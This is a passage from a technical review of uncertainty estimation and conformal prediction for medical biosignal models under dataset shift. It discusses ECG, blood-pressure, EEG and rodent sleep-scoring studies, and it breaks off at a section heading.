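Xia, Han and Mascolo (2022) ran an early test on body signals in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification on Biosignal Classification Tasks under Dataset Shift*. They trained networks to detect COVID-19 from coughs, breathing and speech, to find abnormal sounds in lung recordings, and to classify short single-lead ECGs as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation or another rhythm. For each task they compared plain softmax, temperature scaling, dropout, a variational Bayesian network and an ensemble of ten. They then corrupted the test recordings at five levels of severity. Depending on the task, they added random noise or the sound of TV news, cut off the peaks, dropped samples, or blanked out between 20% and 80% of the signal.

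Accuracy fell as the corruption got worse, so the average entropy should have risen. In the COVID-19 task, entropy fell for most methods at the highest level of one type of corruption and at every level of another. In the lung task, entropy usually rose, but too little, and the gap between confidence and accuracy widened for every method. Xia and colleagues also tried to use entropy to tell corrupted lung recordings from clean ones. With the ensemble and the Bayesian network, they were right less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

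Noise can lower a network's stated doubt even when its answer is wrong. For one abnormal ECG without AF, the Bayesian network's entropy was 1.09, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three classes, so the network was almost completely undecided. After the researchers added noise, the network wrongly classified the recording as normal, and its entropy fell to 0.98.

Noise can lower entropy when it resembles one of the classes. In the COVID-19 task, heavy random noise pushed every method except the Bayesian one towards "negative", while TV sound pushed the predictions towards "positive". Temperature scaling did not prevent the overconfidence because the researchers had fitted the temperature on clean recordings. The ensemble did slightly better than the other methods.

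The COVID-19 result needs some caution because that network was right only 68% of the time on clean recordings. A calibrated two-class network with 68% confidence already has 90% of the maximum entropy, so entropy had little room to rise, but this doesn't explain why it fell. A bigger limitation is that artificial noise leaves the patients, the hospital and the labels unchanged, so these tests provide little evidence about new people.

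### Why confidence can grow far from the training data

*Inadequacy of common stochastic neural networks for reliable clinical decision support* (Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general reason for overconfidence. Most modern networks use rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. As the input changes, the network's class scores follow straight lines that join at corners. Beyond the training data, nothing bends the last line, so the scores keep changing at the same rate.

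Suppose a network scores atrial fibrillation (AF) 2 points higher than "not AF" for a signal at the edge of its training data, which gives AF a probability of 88%. If that gap grows in proportion to distance, a signal five times as far out has a gap of 10, and the network gives AF a probability above 99.99% despite having no training data near that signal.

An ensemble may not help. At the edge of the training data, five networks might have score differences of 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4, which give probabilities between 83% and 92%. Five times as far out, the differences range from 8 to 12. Their spread is five times as large, but all five probabilities are above 99.9%, so a measure of disagreement based on probabilities is practically zero. Networks that predict blood pressure have no softmax at the end, so their disagreement can keep growing with distance.

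Gaps inside the training data may be harder to detect than points outside its range. Lindenmeyer and colleagues trained a network on clusters of points that alternated between high and low, then removed some clusters and trained again. The network joined the remaining clusters with nearly straight lines. Several networks trained this way would make similar predictions in the gap, because the data fix both ends of each line. The medical equivalent is a patient whose measurements are each ordinary but form a new combination. Lindenmeyer and colleagues consider this case more important in medicine than extreme values.

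The researchers also studied the problem in real data, using the first 48 hours of measurements from 21,139 intensive-care patients to predict death in hospital. An ensemble of 33 networks and a network with two Bayesian layers both performed well, with ranking scores of 0.868 and 0.862. Leaving out the half of the patients on whom the ensemble's networks disagreed most raised its score by 0.056. But disagreement was highest for patients with intermediate predicted risk, and dropping those patients makes ranking easier anyway. When the researchers removed this effect by comparing only patients with similar predicted risk, the ensemble's gain shrank to 0.014, and the Bayesian network's shrank from 0.037 to 0.002.

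Lindenmeyer and colleagues conclude that neither method reliably detects unfamiliar patients. Their evidence is indirect, because all the test patients came from the same hospital as the training patients. Where training data are plentiful, epistemic uncertainty may correctly be low and have little to do with individual errors. *Bayesian Modelling in Practice* (2019) reached the opposite conclusion using the same source of intensive-care records. Its Bayesian network also predicted mortality, and its uncertainty rose significantly for patients from outside the training domain. Both results can be right, because average uncertainty can rise across a group even if the method can't identify which patients in it will be misjudged.

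### Blood pressure on four outside datasets

Testing these claims properly requires labelled recordings from other places. Moulaeifard and colleagues trained their networks on 10-second windows from surgical patients in VitalDB and tested them on four outside collections. Sensors and UCI contain 5-second windows from intensive care, BCG contains 5-second windows from 40 mostly healthy people in a laboratory, and PPGBP contains 2.1-second recordings from people with cardiovascular disease. The table gives average errors and average stated standard deviations for systolic pressure, in mmHg. The figures for the single network are medians over five random seeds.

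| Test data | Single network: error | Single network: stated uncertainty | Ensemble: error | Ensemble: stated uncertainty | Ensemble: disagreement only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VitalDB, new patients | 12.83 | 10.92 | 12.33 | 11.59 | 3.96 |
| BCG | 13.59 | 11.13 | 12.76 | 12.62 | 6.21 |
| Sensors | 18.70 | 11.67 | 18.32 | 14.60 | 8.07 |
| UCI | 19.78 | 12.20 | 19.05 | 15.59 | 8.87 |
| PPGBP | 19.33 | 12.58 | 16.83 | 16.90 | 10.69 |

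The single network's predicted uncertainty rose on every outside dataset, but by far too little. On PPGBP, the error grew by 51% and the predicted uncertainty by 15%. For Gaussian errors, the average error is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, so an average error of 19.33 mmHg corresponds to a standard deviation of about 24 mmHg, but the network predicted 12.58 mmHg. The rise was also so small that someone who saw only the predicted uncertainty could easily mistake a change of random seed for a change of hospital. On VitalDB, the interquartile range of predicted uncertainty across the five seeds was 4.8 mmHg, nearly three times the increase from VitalDB to PPGBP.

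The ensemble did better because the disagreement among its members could increase. On PPGBP, this disagreement rose from 3.96 to 10.69 mmHg, and total uncertainty increased by 46% while error increased by 36%. On Sensors and UCI, however, error grew by about half, while uncertainty grew by only 26% and 35%, respectively. Dropout did worse. At a dropout rate of 40%, its error was 72% higher on UCI than on VitalDB, but its stated uncertainty was only 17% higher.

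An error shared by all members of the ensemble would explain why it fell short on those two datasets. The average systolic pressure is 115 mmHg in the training data, 134 in Sensors and 132 in UCI. When a signal contains little usable information, a network trained to minimise its error predicts something close to the training average. Every member would then predict too low a pressure for most intensive-care patients, and the predictions would differ little from each other. The average in PPGBP is 128 mmHg, so the same tendency would cause smaller errors there.

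Ensemble disagreement is a poor indicator of error size. It was highest on PPGBP, where the ensemble's error was smaller than on Sensors or UCI. On BCG it rose by more than half, although the error hardly changed. Disagreement did reflect differences in the data, but differences in the signal do not always increase the error.

A well-calibrated interval has limited value around a useless prediction, so the size of the errors matters too. If the pressures in each outside dataset are roughly Gaussian, predicting that dataset's own average for every patient would give an error of about 17 mmHg on Sensors, 16 on PPGBP, 12 on BCG and 9 on UCI. The ensemble's error was slightly larger on the first three and twice as large on UCI. A clinic with a few dozen cuff readings could estimate its own average accurately enough to match the ensemble.

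### Correcting at home for use elsewhere

Moulaeifard and colleagues also corrected the uncertainty estimates, using the 45 calibration patients from VitalDB. For the ensemble with predicted spreads, conformal prediction lowered the Winkler score of the 95% intervals (lower is better) from 165 to 128 on Sensors, from 173 to 136 on UCI and from 131 to 110 on PPGBP. The 68% intervals barely changed.

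The correction based on surgical patients in VitalDB probably helped with intensive-care patients at another hospital because the networks were already overconfident on VitalDB, where the same correction improved the ensemble's score from 89 to 76. The researchers had decided when to stop training without considering the interval widths. The correction repaired that fault on the new data too, but it could not account for the extra error there. If errors were Gaussian and as large as the ensemble's, the best possible score for intervals of constant width would be about 72 on VitalDB, 107 on Sensors and 112 on UCI. The corrected intervals scored about 5% worse than that on VitalDB and about 20% worse on the two intensive-care datasets.

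A correction fitted on one dataset can also make the intervals worse on another. On VitalDB, the stated uncertainty of the squared-error ensemble needed to be about five times larger. On PPGBP, the same five networks disagreed so much that their stated standard deviation was already 25 mmHg. Multiplying that by five gives about 126 mmHg and a 95% interval some 500 mmHg wide. The Winkler score worsened from 126 to 576 after conformal prediction and to 574 after variance scaling. Isotonic regression gave 168, probably because it can't return a larger variance than the largest group average in the calibration set. All three corrections assume that a given amount of disagreement means the same amount of error on both datasets, which was not true here.

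The ranking of methods in these experiments is less certain than it appears. To see which differences could be due to chance, Moulaeifard and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples of windows from each test set and recalculated the scores. This treats windows from the same person as independent, which makes the confidence intervals too narrow. If all of a person's windows had the same error, the intervals should be nearly nine times as wide on BCG, which has about 77 windows per person, and 20 times as wide on VitalDB, which has 400. The correct widths are somewhere between the reported ones and these extremes, but even a small part of that increase could change the conclusions. On BCG, a network trained with squared error and a 40% dropout rate beat one that predicted the spread and used a 4% dropout rate by 0.60 mmHg, with an interval from 0.38 to 0.80. An interval three times as wide would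 include zero. Sampling people instead of individual windows would solve the problem.

The researchers conclude that ensembles predict more robustly than dropout on outside data. For systolic pressure, an ensemble had the lowest error on UCI and PPGBP, and a dropout network had the lowest on BCG and Sensors. The evidence for ensembles is stronger on stated uncertainty, which rose more for ensembles than for dropout on all four datasets.

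### Mice, rats and other laboratories

Sørensen and colleagues tested many more methods on classification. They trained two networks on 169 day-long recordings from ordinary mice to label each 4-second window as wakefulness, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. The networks were U-Sleep, a convolutional design adapted from human sleep scoring, and CNN-GRU, which adds a recurrent layer that processes the windows in order. The familiar test set had 36 recordings from other ordinary mice. The shifted test sets had 28 recordings from mice with narcolepsy and 22 from three other laboratories, including mutant mice and rats. Those laboratories placed both brain electrodes on the surface, whereas the training recordings had one electrode deep inside the brain.

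The average entropy of a network's predictions is the log loss it would have if its probabilities were correct. Comparing this implied loss with the actual loss shows whether the stated doubt rose enough. The table compares the two on the shifted recordings, averaged over the five groups of animals. The ensemble and MultiSWAG, which fits a Gaussian in each of several basins, both used ten networks.

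| Network and method | Accuracy: familiar / shifted | Implied loss, shifted | Actual loss, shifted | Calibration error (points): familiar / shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Sleep, single | 93.8% / 84.6% | 0.22 | 0.48 | 1.7 / 7.7 |
| U-Sleep, temperature scaling | 93.8% / 84.6% | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.6 / 7.2 |
| U-Sleep, mean-field | 94.4% / 85.1% | 0.50 | 0.42 | 7.3 / 10.0 |
| U-Sleep, SWAG | 95.4% / 86.7% | 0.28 | 0.38 | 1.6 / 5.5 |
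| U-Sleep, ensemble | 95.4% / 89.0% | 0.32 | 0.30 | 2.1 / 4.7 |
| U-Sleep, MultiSWAG | 95.6% / 88.9% | 0.31 | 0.31 | 1.7 / 4.8 |
| CNN-GRU, single | 94.6% / 86.4% | 0.24 | 0.42 | 1.5 / 7.1 |
| CNN-GRU, ensemble | 95.1% / 88.0% | 0.28 | 0.35 | 1.4 / 6.6 |
| CNN-GRU, MultiSWAG | 95.5% / 86.8% | 0.34 | 0.35 | 2.0 / 7.2 |

The choice of method made little difference on familiar recordings. On shifted ones, the single U-Sleep network lost more than twice as much accuracy as its probabilities implied. The ensemble lost about as much as its probabilities implied, and it was more than four points more accurate than the single network. This is the best evidence so far that averaging over networks can keep the stated doubt in line with the errors.

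The ensemble succeeded partly because it was slightly underconfident on the familiar recordings, where its implied loss was 0.18 and its actual loss was 0.14. On the shifted recordings, its actual loss roughly doubled while its implied loss grew by about 80%, which closed the gap. A larger shift could have left it overconfident. Bench and colleagues' blood-pressure ensembles behaved similarly, with intervals that were too wide for familiar patients and about right for new ones.

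The benefit also depended on the network. With CNN-GRU, the ensemble was still overconfident on the shifted recordings. MultiSWAG's doubt was about right on average there, but its calibration error was no lower than the single network's. This can happen when a method is overconfident about some groups of animals and underconfident about others, so the errors cancel in the average. Calibration did vary widely between the groups, and some methods became underconfident.

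Sørensen and colleagues also checked whether the average entropy of a whole recording could separate shifted recordings from familiar ones. On the ranking score used earlier, where guessing gives 0.5, the single U-Sleep network scored 0.72, and the best multi-basin methods reached 0.83 with U-Sleep and 0.85 with CNN-GRU. Two older sleep-scoring programs, Spindle and Somnotate, scored higher, at 0.88 and 0.86, but both were severely overconfident. On the shifted recordings, Spindle's implied loss was 0.06 and its actual loss was 0.68. Its entropy was very low on all recordings but slightly higher on unfamiliar ones. The ranking score depends only on this order, so a method can detect shifted recordings well even when its probabilities are badly wrong.

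These alarms concern whole days of data. A 24-hour recording contains 21,600 windows, and averaging over all of them can reveal a small difference that would be invisible in any one window. Xia and colleagues tried to flag single short recordings and did little better than chance. (The tests of entropy on individual sleep windows, for finding artefacts and scorers' disagreements, gave mixed results.)

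The advantage of combining separately trained networks probably extends beyond rodents, since it agrees with earlier work on images and with the blood-pressure results. The changes tested were also realistic, because laboratories differ in their equipment, electrode positions and scoring habits just as hospitals do. The size of the benefit may differ in people, however. Human patients vary in age, illness and medication far more than laboratory mice do, and implanted electrodes avoid many of the problems of a loose watch or scalp electrode. Human sleep scoring also has more stages. The four outside groups had between four and eight recordings each, which is too few to predict how the methods would rank in a particular hospital.

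The outside recordings also had different scorers, so some of the measured errors may be differences in scoring convention. No uncertainty method can predict from the signal alone that another laboratory uses a different boundary between two stages.

### Building distance into the network

Ensembles can only detect unfamiliar inputs if their members happen to disagree about them. The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) instead makes uncertainty depend on distance from the training data. Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can stretch its inputs, which helps the network keep dissimilar inputs apart. The last layer is an approximate Gaussian process, whose variance is low near training examples and grows with distance. With a single training example and no noise, the variance as a share of its maximum is

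1 − exp(−*d*²/ℓ²)

where *d* is the distance to the example and ℓ is a length scale. The variance is zero at the example itself, 63% of the maximum at a distance of ℓ and 98% at twice that distance. Unlike the disagreement of an ensemble, it can't stay low by coincidence far from all the data, provided that the distances inside the network are meaningful.

*Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (2025), from the same Leipzig institute as the 2024 study, compared SNGP with an ensemble for predicting death in intensive care. The researchers simulated unfamiliar patients by replacing entries in the records with random numbers, which is easy to spot, or by swapping entries between patients, which is more subtle. Both methods predicted mortality equally well, with a ranking score of 0.85, but SNGP was better at quantifying epistemic uncertainty for individual patients.

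Blattmann, Lindenmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation*, found a similar result for prostate cancer. They predicted which of 7,664 men would die of the disease within 13 years, using 34 variables such as tumour stage, treatment and smoking. Ensembles, mean-field networks and SNGP all had ranking scores of 0.86 and well-calibrated probabilities on familiar data. But the epistemic uncertainty estimates from the ensembles and mean-field networks were systematically biased, while those from SNGP were more reliable.

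This is promising, but neither experiment used raw waveforms, and an altered record is not the same as a patient from another hospital. It is also unclear what distance should mean. *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* notes that one odd heart-rate reading may matter much less than an unexpected drug. For a pulse signal, a new sensor might change the waveform a lot without affecting the useful information, while a small change in the waveform's shape could accompany a large change in blood pressure. SNGP would have to learn distances that reflect this, using the same limited training data as any other network.

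### Using a rise in doubt as an alarm

The evidence that ensembles can detect unfamiliar data is strongest for groups of recordings. Disagreement between the blood-pressure networks rose on all four outside datasets, and the average entropy of the sleep ensembles rose on shifted recordings. A hospital with a new sensor could run an ensemble on its first few hundred patients and compare the average disagreement with that on the original test set. A clear rise would be a good reason to collect reference readings before using the predictions. It would not show how large the errors are, since disagreement rose more on PPGBP than on UCI.

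The stated doubt rose in step with the errors for the U-Sleep ensemble on average and for the blood-pressure ensemble on PPGBP. It did not do so for the blood-pressure ensemble on either intensive-care dataset, or for single networks wherever the errors grew substantially. Correcting the uncertainty estimates beforehand on familiar patients did not eliminate the mismatch.

There is hardly any evidence that ensembles or Bayesian networks can reliably detect a single unfamiliar window from a patient, which is what a doctor with only one reading would need. Low uncertainty on a new patient's reading is therefore weak evidence that the training data included similar patients.

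## Whether promised coverage holds for new patients and for each group

Conformal prediction can guarantee coverage even when the network does not detect that a patient is unfamiliar, but only if the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable. Datasets of body signals often violate this condition because they typically contain many windows from few people.

### A new patient is not just another window

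The separate-patient calibration set of Bench and colleagues has 16,200 blood-pressure windows from 45 people, an average of 360 each. A window from a 46th patient would not be exchangeable with these, because it could be picked out even after shuffling. It would be the only window without hundreds of others that have a similar pulse shape, sensor fit and typical error. If the network reads 15 mmHg too low for one person, it probably does so in most of that person's windows, and this reveals little about its error on the 46th patient.

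Exchangeability can also fail within one patient, for example when a model is calibrated on the first hour of data and predicts in the third. It implies that the order of the windows makes no difference, but blood pressure drifts during an operation and a watch strap loosens during the day.

Splitting windows at random hides both problems. Every window then has the same chance of landing in the calibration set, so the coverage guarantee holds, but only for other windows from the same patients and period. In the PPG experiments, one network's 68% conformal intervals contained the true value 68% of the time when the splits shared patients and 59% of the time when they did not.

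Average coverage can also conceal large differences between people. Suppose a method covers 99% of the windows from 37 of the 45 people and 50% of the windows from the other eight. Its average coverage is 90%, yet for eight people the interval is wrong half the time. If people in general differ in these proportions, the measured coverage varies by chance as follows:

| Recordings | Total windows | Standard deviation of measured coverage |
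|---|---|---|
| 45 people, 10 windows each | 450 | 3.0 points |
| 45 people, 360 windows each | 16,200 | 2.8 points |
| 450 people, 36 windows each | 16,200 | 0.9 points |
| 16,200 people, 1 window each | 16,200 | 0.2 points |

Recording 36 times as many windows from the same 45 people hardly helps, because the 16,200 windows provide roughly as much information about differences between patients as 45 independent samples would.

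### When the mix of signals changes

Some remedies assume covariate shift, which means that the mix of signals changes but the distribution of true values for a given signal stays the same. In the earlier example, 90% of windows were quiet, with an error standard deviation of 6 mmHg, and 10% were noisy, with a standard deviation of 25 mmHg. An interval of ±12 mmHg covered 96% of the quiet windows and 37% of the noisy ones, or 90% overall. If a hospital's patients move more and 30% of its windows are noisy, coverage falls to 78%.

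Weighted conformal prediction weights each calibration score by how common that kind of signal is in the new setting relative to the calibration data. Here a noisy window gets a weight of 3 and a quiet one gets 0.78. This restores 90% coverage but doubles the width of every interval, to ±24 mmHg.

The weights are easy to find here because there are only two kinds of window. For a pulse wave of 1,250 numbers, a program has to estimate how common each waveform is in both settings, which is very hard. If a new sensor produces signals unlike any in the calibration set, there are no similar examples to weight. The assumption also fails if the same waveform goes with a higher pressure in people with stiffer arteries.

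Neighbourhood conformal prediction is designed to make coverage more even from the start. For each new window, it finds the calibration windows whose internal network features are most similar, gives the closest ones more weight, and sets the threshold from their scores. If it could separate quiet from noisy windows perfectly, its intervals would be about ±10 mmHg for quiet windows and ±41 mmHg for noisy ones. With 30% noisy windows, the average would be about ±19 mmHg, narrower than the weighted method's ±24 mmHg, and coverage would stay at 90% whatever the proportion of noisy windows.

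*Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings* (Chatterjee, Razin and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that, under covariate shift, the change in coverage equals the covariance between a signal's weight and its local surplus or shortfall of coverage. Coverage therefore falls when the new setting has more of the signals that the method already covers badly. Making coverage more even across signals limits the drop, but only if the neighbours are informative. A 90% threshold from 50 neighbours depends on the five or so with the largest errors, and all 50 may come from one or two people.

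### An EEG result that needs an explanation

Chatterjee and colleagues tested four variants of conformal prediction on EEG recordings: the plain version, the weighted version, the neighbourhood version, and a simpler local version that sets the threshold from the nearest cluster of calibration windows. One task was to sort 113,353 segments into six classes (three kinds of abnormal discharge, eye movements, artefacts and background activity), and the other was to tell normal from abnormal recordings. For each task, they pooled the segments and set aside 15% for calibration and 15% for testing.

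At an 80% target, the neighbourhood version had 25% greater coverage than plain conformal prediction, with only a modest increase in set size. A similar gap appears in *PyHealth 2.0* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for medical AI that includes these methods. Its results for the six-class data, with random splits and a 90% target, were as follows:

| Method | Coverage | Average set size |
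|---|---|---|
| Plain | 75% | 1.11 |
| Weighted | 75% | 1.11 |
| Nearest cluster | 75% | 1.23 |
| Neighbourhood | 92% | 1.25 |

The plain method's 75% coverage is surprising. Under a random split, coverage should be about 90%, however poor the network is and however alike the windows from one patient are. Chatterjee and colleagues used 17,003 windows each for calibration and testing, so chance should shift coverage by only about a third of a percentage point. They attribute poor coverage to differences between patients. But their calibration and test sets each held exactly 15% of the segments, which suggests that they split the data by segment. A random split by segment leaves no systematic difference between the patients in the two sets.

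When no class passes the threshold, PyHealth's current code for the neighbourhood method adds the most probable class, while its code for the plain method leaves the set empty. Adding a class can raise the neighbourhood method's coverage above its target. Empty sets can't explain the plain method's shortfall, because its threshold already allows for them.

The other clue is that the code's EEG example reports the error rate for each class separately. Suppose one common class makes up 80% of the windows and has 95% coverage, while the five rare classes have 71%. Coverage over all windows is about 90%, as promised, but a simple average over the six classes is 75%. If the researchers averaged this way, the neighbourhood method's advantage would be better coverage of rare classes, which would be useful but would not show that the method handles new patients. This is only a guess, and until someone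 explains the shortfall, the gain over the plain method is weak evidence for neighbourhood calibration.

The weighted version barely changed coverage. This is expected on a random split, because both sets have the same mix of signals and every weight should be 1. This result doesn't show whether weighting would help at another hospital.

A clinic needs coverage to hold for unseen patients, which a random split can't test. Chatterjee and colleagues found that the neighbourhood version missed a 99% target even on their own data, and concluded that it may be unsuitable where safety is critical. None of the four variants uses the patient as the unit of calibration. According to the notes in PyHealth's code, the neighbourhood method assumes exchangeability and does not correct for covariate shift.

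### Forecasts calibrated on about six people

Wang and colleagues kept patients separate when they built 95% intervals for vital-sign forecasts. They used two datasets, one with minute-by-minute readings from 57 intensive-care patients and another with hourly readings from 2,485 patients. On the first, the network used the previous five minutes to forecast heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation and three blood pressures up to three minutes ahead.

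A second network, trained to rebuild the input from the first network's internal features, provided the uncertainty estimate. It should rebuild unfamiliar inputs badly, so a larger rebuilding error signals more uncertainty. On the minute data, the rebuilding error had a correlation of 0.43 with the forecast error one minute ahead and 0.37 three minutes ahead, compared with 0.19 and 0.12 for dropout's uncertainty. On the hourly data, the rebuilding error's correlations were 0.28 and 0.23.

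They turned this measure into intervals in two ways. The first, the neighbour method described earlier, uses the forecast errors of calibration windows with similar rebuilding errors. The second, a Gaussian copula, transforms both kinds of error to follow a normal distribution and fits a joint distribution to them. On the minute data, both methods came closer to the target coverage than the conformal baselines, with slightly wider intervals. On the hourly data, which had only 1,244 calibration windows, the copula did best and the neighbour method's coverage was worse.

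The published comparison rescales every score so that the best method gets 0 and the worst gets 1, so it shows which methods came closest to 95% coverage but not whether any reached it. The overall ranking depends mostly on coverage. Its formula penalizes falling three points short of 95% coverage about as much as widening every interval by the variable's entire range.

The small number of patients is a greater concern. A tenth of the 57 patients, or about six, supplied all 8,765 calibration windows for the minute data, and about eleven supplied the test windows. These are too few people to establish 95% coverage for a new patient. The neighbour method used only the 94 most similar windows for each forecast, and these could easily all come from one patient.

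### Calibrating on people

A more direct remedy is to treat people as the exchangeable units. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, do this by giving every person in the calibration set the same total weight, however many windows they supplied. The new patient gets the same weight, placed on an infinitely large score because their errors are unknown. With 45 calibration patients, each has a weight of 1/46, divided equally among their windows.

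Reserving a share for the new patient makes the intervals wider. The table shows the cost for a 90% target if the errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 11.6 mmHg:

| People in the calibration set | Percentile of the scores used | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or fewer | none | infinite |
| 10 | 99th | ± 30 mmHg |
| 20 | 94.5th | ± 22 mmHg |
| 45 | 92nd | ± 20 mmHg |
| 450 | 90.2th | ± 19 mmHg |

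This method needs at least 19 calibration patients to return finite intervals at a 95% coverage target. Wang and colleagues had six, so it would return infinite intervals no matter how many windows those patients supplied.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with a coverage target of 80%. With ten calibration groups, the method had 86% coverage, while a version without the reserved share had 77% coverage and intervals about a fifth narrower. With 50 groups, coverage was 81% with the reserved share and 80% without it, and the interval widths differed by 4%.

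The guarantee requires the new patient to come from the same population as the calibration patients. Windows within a patient must also be exchangeable, so the new window should come from a typical moment of the recording, not always from the end. Even then, the guarantee is an average over patients, so a method that covers 99% of windows for most patients and 50% for the rest can still satisfy it.

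Another option is to use one score per person. Tassopoulou, Stamouli and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands*, predicted how brain volumes change over a series of clinic visits and scored each person by the largest scaled error at any visit. Their 90% bands contain every measurement for 90% of people, a much stronger promise than covering 90% of measurements. This method suits a handful of visits better than a long recording. If each patient had 360 windows with independent Gaussian errors of 11.6 mmHg, covering every window for 90% of patients would take a band of about ±42 mmHg, compared with the ±19 mmHg needed to cover 90% of windows. The band would be narrower if a patient's errors were positively correlated.

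*Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) distinguishes predicting for a new person from predicting again for a known one. A new patient who has a few readings falls into the second case, where one valid approach is to calibrate on that patient's data alone. Nine cuff readings would be enough for a finite 90% interval if their order didn't matter, but the interval would depend entirely on the largest of the nine errors.

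In *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*, Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026) use half of a new person's readings to adjust the prediction and the other half, together with other people's data, to set the width of the prediction interval. They tested the method on simulations and American income data, not on body signals. It assumes that the number of readings per person is unrelated to the values of those readings. This may not hold in intensive care, where sicker patients often stay longer and so have more readings.

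### Separate thresholds for classes and groups

Coverage can fall short for particular diagnoses as well as for particular patients. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) tested adaptive prediction sets on photographs of seven skin conditions. Overall coverage met the target, but it was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for every other condition, including melanoma, the most dangerous.

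The usual remedy, Mondrian conformal prediction, computes a separate threshold for each class or group. For AF, the set includes "AF" if its score passes a threshold computed from the calibration windows that show AF, and "not AF" if its score passes a threshold computed from the windows that do not. The guarantee then applies to each class, but the sets are larger for classes that the network classifies poorly. A hospital can define the groups by anything it knows about the patient, such as age, sex or sensor type.

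In the brain-volume study, bands calibrated on the whole population missed the target coverage in several groups defined by sex, race, diagnosis, education or a genetic risk factor. Calibrating separate bands for each group restored it, but the study had data from 2,200 people, far more than most collections of labelled pulse recordings.

Separate thresholds become useless when groups are too small. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), an audit of Alzheimer's forecasts, warns that coverage holds only when each group is large enough. Dividing 45 patients into five equal age groups leaves nine in each. With one window per person, the 90% threshold would be the largest error in the group, so one unusual patient would set the interval width for the whole age group. Splitting each age group by sex would leave too few people for a finite interval at 90%. The AF calibration set of Bench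 and colleagues has 20 people with AF windows and 14 with other windows. Counting each person once, both classes are large enough for a 90% target, but only the AF class is large enough for 95%.

Mehrtens and colleagues add that it is debatable whether a hospital with that much extra data should use it for calibration or to train a better network. For a rare condition, training may help more, but then the hospital can't promise coverage for that condition.

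Researchers also have to test the thresholds on people whose data wasn't used to set them. PyHealth's documentation has a sleep-scoring example with a target error rate of 30% for one sleep stage and 15% for the other four. The measured rates match these targets almost perfectly, but that is guaranteed because the example calibrates and tests on the same recordings.

### Recalibrating after the network is in use

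None of these methods can guarantee much if the new population is very different. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), which used kidney-disease records instead of signals, prediction sets with a 90% target covered only 22% to 25% of patients from another source. For two of the models, nearly every set still contained a single answer, so the output looked decisive but was wrong about three times in four. The paper recommends treating such a sharp drop in coverage as a warning, but a hospital can calculate coverage only if it has the true diagnoses.

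With those diagnoses, the hospital can calibrate again. Mehrtens and colleagues trained a network to find tumours in tissue images from three clinics, and coverage fell below the target at two other clinics. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored it. For body signals, the 1,000 signal windows would have to come from many local patients. If the network makes large errors on local patients, the recalibrated intervals may be too wide to be useful.

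Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, recalibrates continuously. It changes the error rate α that it aims for after every result:

new α = old α + γ × (target error rate − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the step size. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers α from 10% to 5.5%, which widens the next interval. Each success raises α by 0.5 percentage points, so nine successes cancel one miss. Three misses in a row from 10% would push α below zero, making the next interval infinite.

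This keeps the long-run share of misses near the target without assuming exchangeability, but intervals can be too narrow for a while and then far too wide. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) tested the method on supply-chain data from the COVID-19 pandemic. The method restored average coverage after a severe shift, but the prediction sets became much less informative. Without it, coverage on eight tasks fell by between 0.1 and 77 percentage points. Standard tests detected a shift in all eight tasks but did not show which ones would fail badly.

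In medicine, the main obstacle is getting the true values. In intensive care, a sensor in an artery supplies them constantly, but a patient who has one doesn't need blood pressure estimated from a pulse signal. A watch wearer might take one cuff reading a day, so the adjustment would take weeks. A clinic might order an ECG only when the watch reports AF. It would then find false alarms but not missed cases, so the adjustment could not correct for the missed cases.

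## Whether noise in the signal can be told apart from ignorance in the model

A watch might give a 50% probability of AF because the strap is loose and half the beats are missing from the signal, or because the signal is clean but comes from someone with a rare rhythm that the training data lacked. The first wearer needs a new recording. The second needs to see a cardiologist, and the network should be trained on data from more such patients. A clinic that could tell these cases apart would avoid unnecessary repeat recordings and referrals.

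### Splitting the entropy

The usual way to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty in classification needs several predictions for each window, from an ensemble or from repeated draws of a network's weights. It divides the entropy as follows:

entropy of the average probability = average entropy of the separate predictions + mutual information

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy serves as the aleatoric part, and the mutual information, which is the disagreement measure from the section on ensembles, serves as the epistemic part. (For blood pressure, the law of total variance does the same job.) In each of these three cases, four networks give AF an average probability of 50%:

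| Networks' probabilities of AF | Total (bits) | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 95%, 95%, 5%, 5% | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 70%, 70%, 30%, 30% | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

Mutual information is the expected fall in the prediction's entropy from learning which network is best. When all four networks give even odds, the entropy stays at 1 bit, so the mutual information is zero. When two give 95% and two give 5%, the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.29, so the mutual information is 0.71 bits.

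The bottom row shows what can happen when the strap is loose and the rhythm is also rare. Noise pulls every network's probability towards 50%, so the epistemic part drops from 0.71 to 0.12, even though the networks still differ on which diagnosis is more likely. With two classes the total can't exceed 1 bit, so a large aleatoric part leaves little room for an epistemic one. The low epistemic value is reasonable if the question is how much a better network would gain from this recording. But a clinic that uses the epistemic part to find unfamiliar patients would tend to miss those with poor recordings.

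### Estimates that rise and fall together

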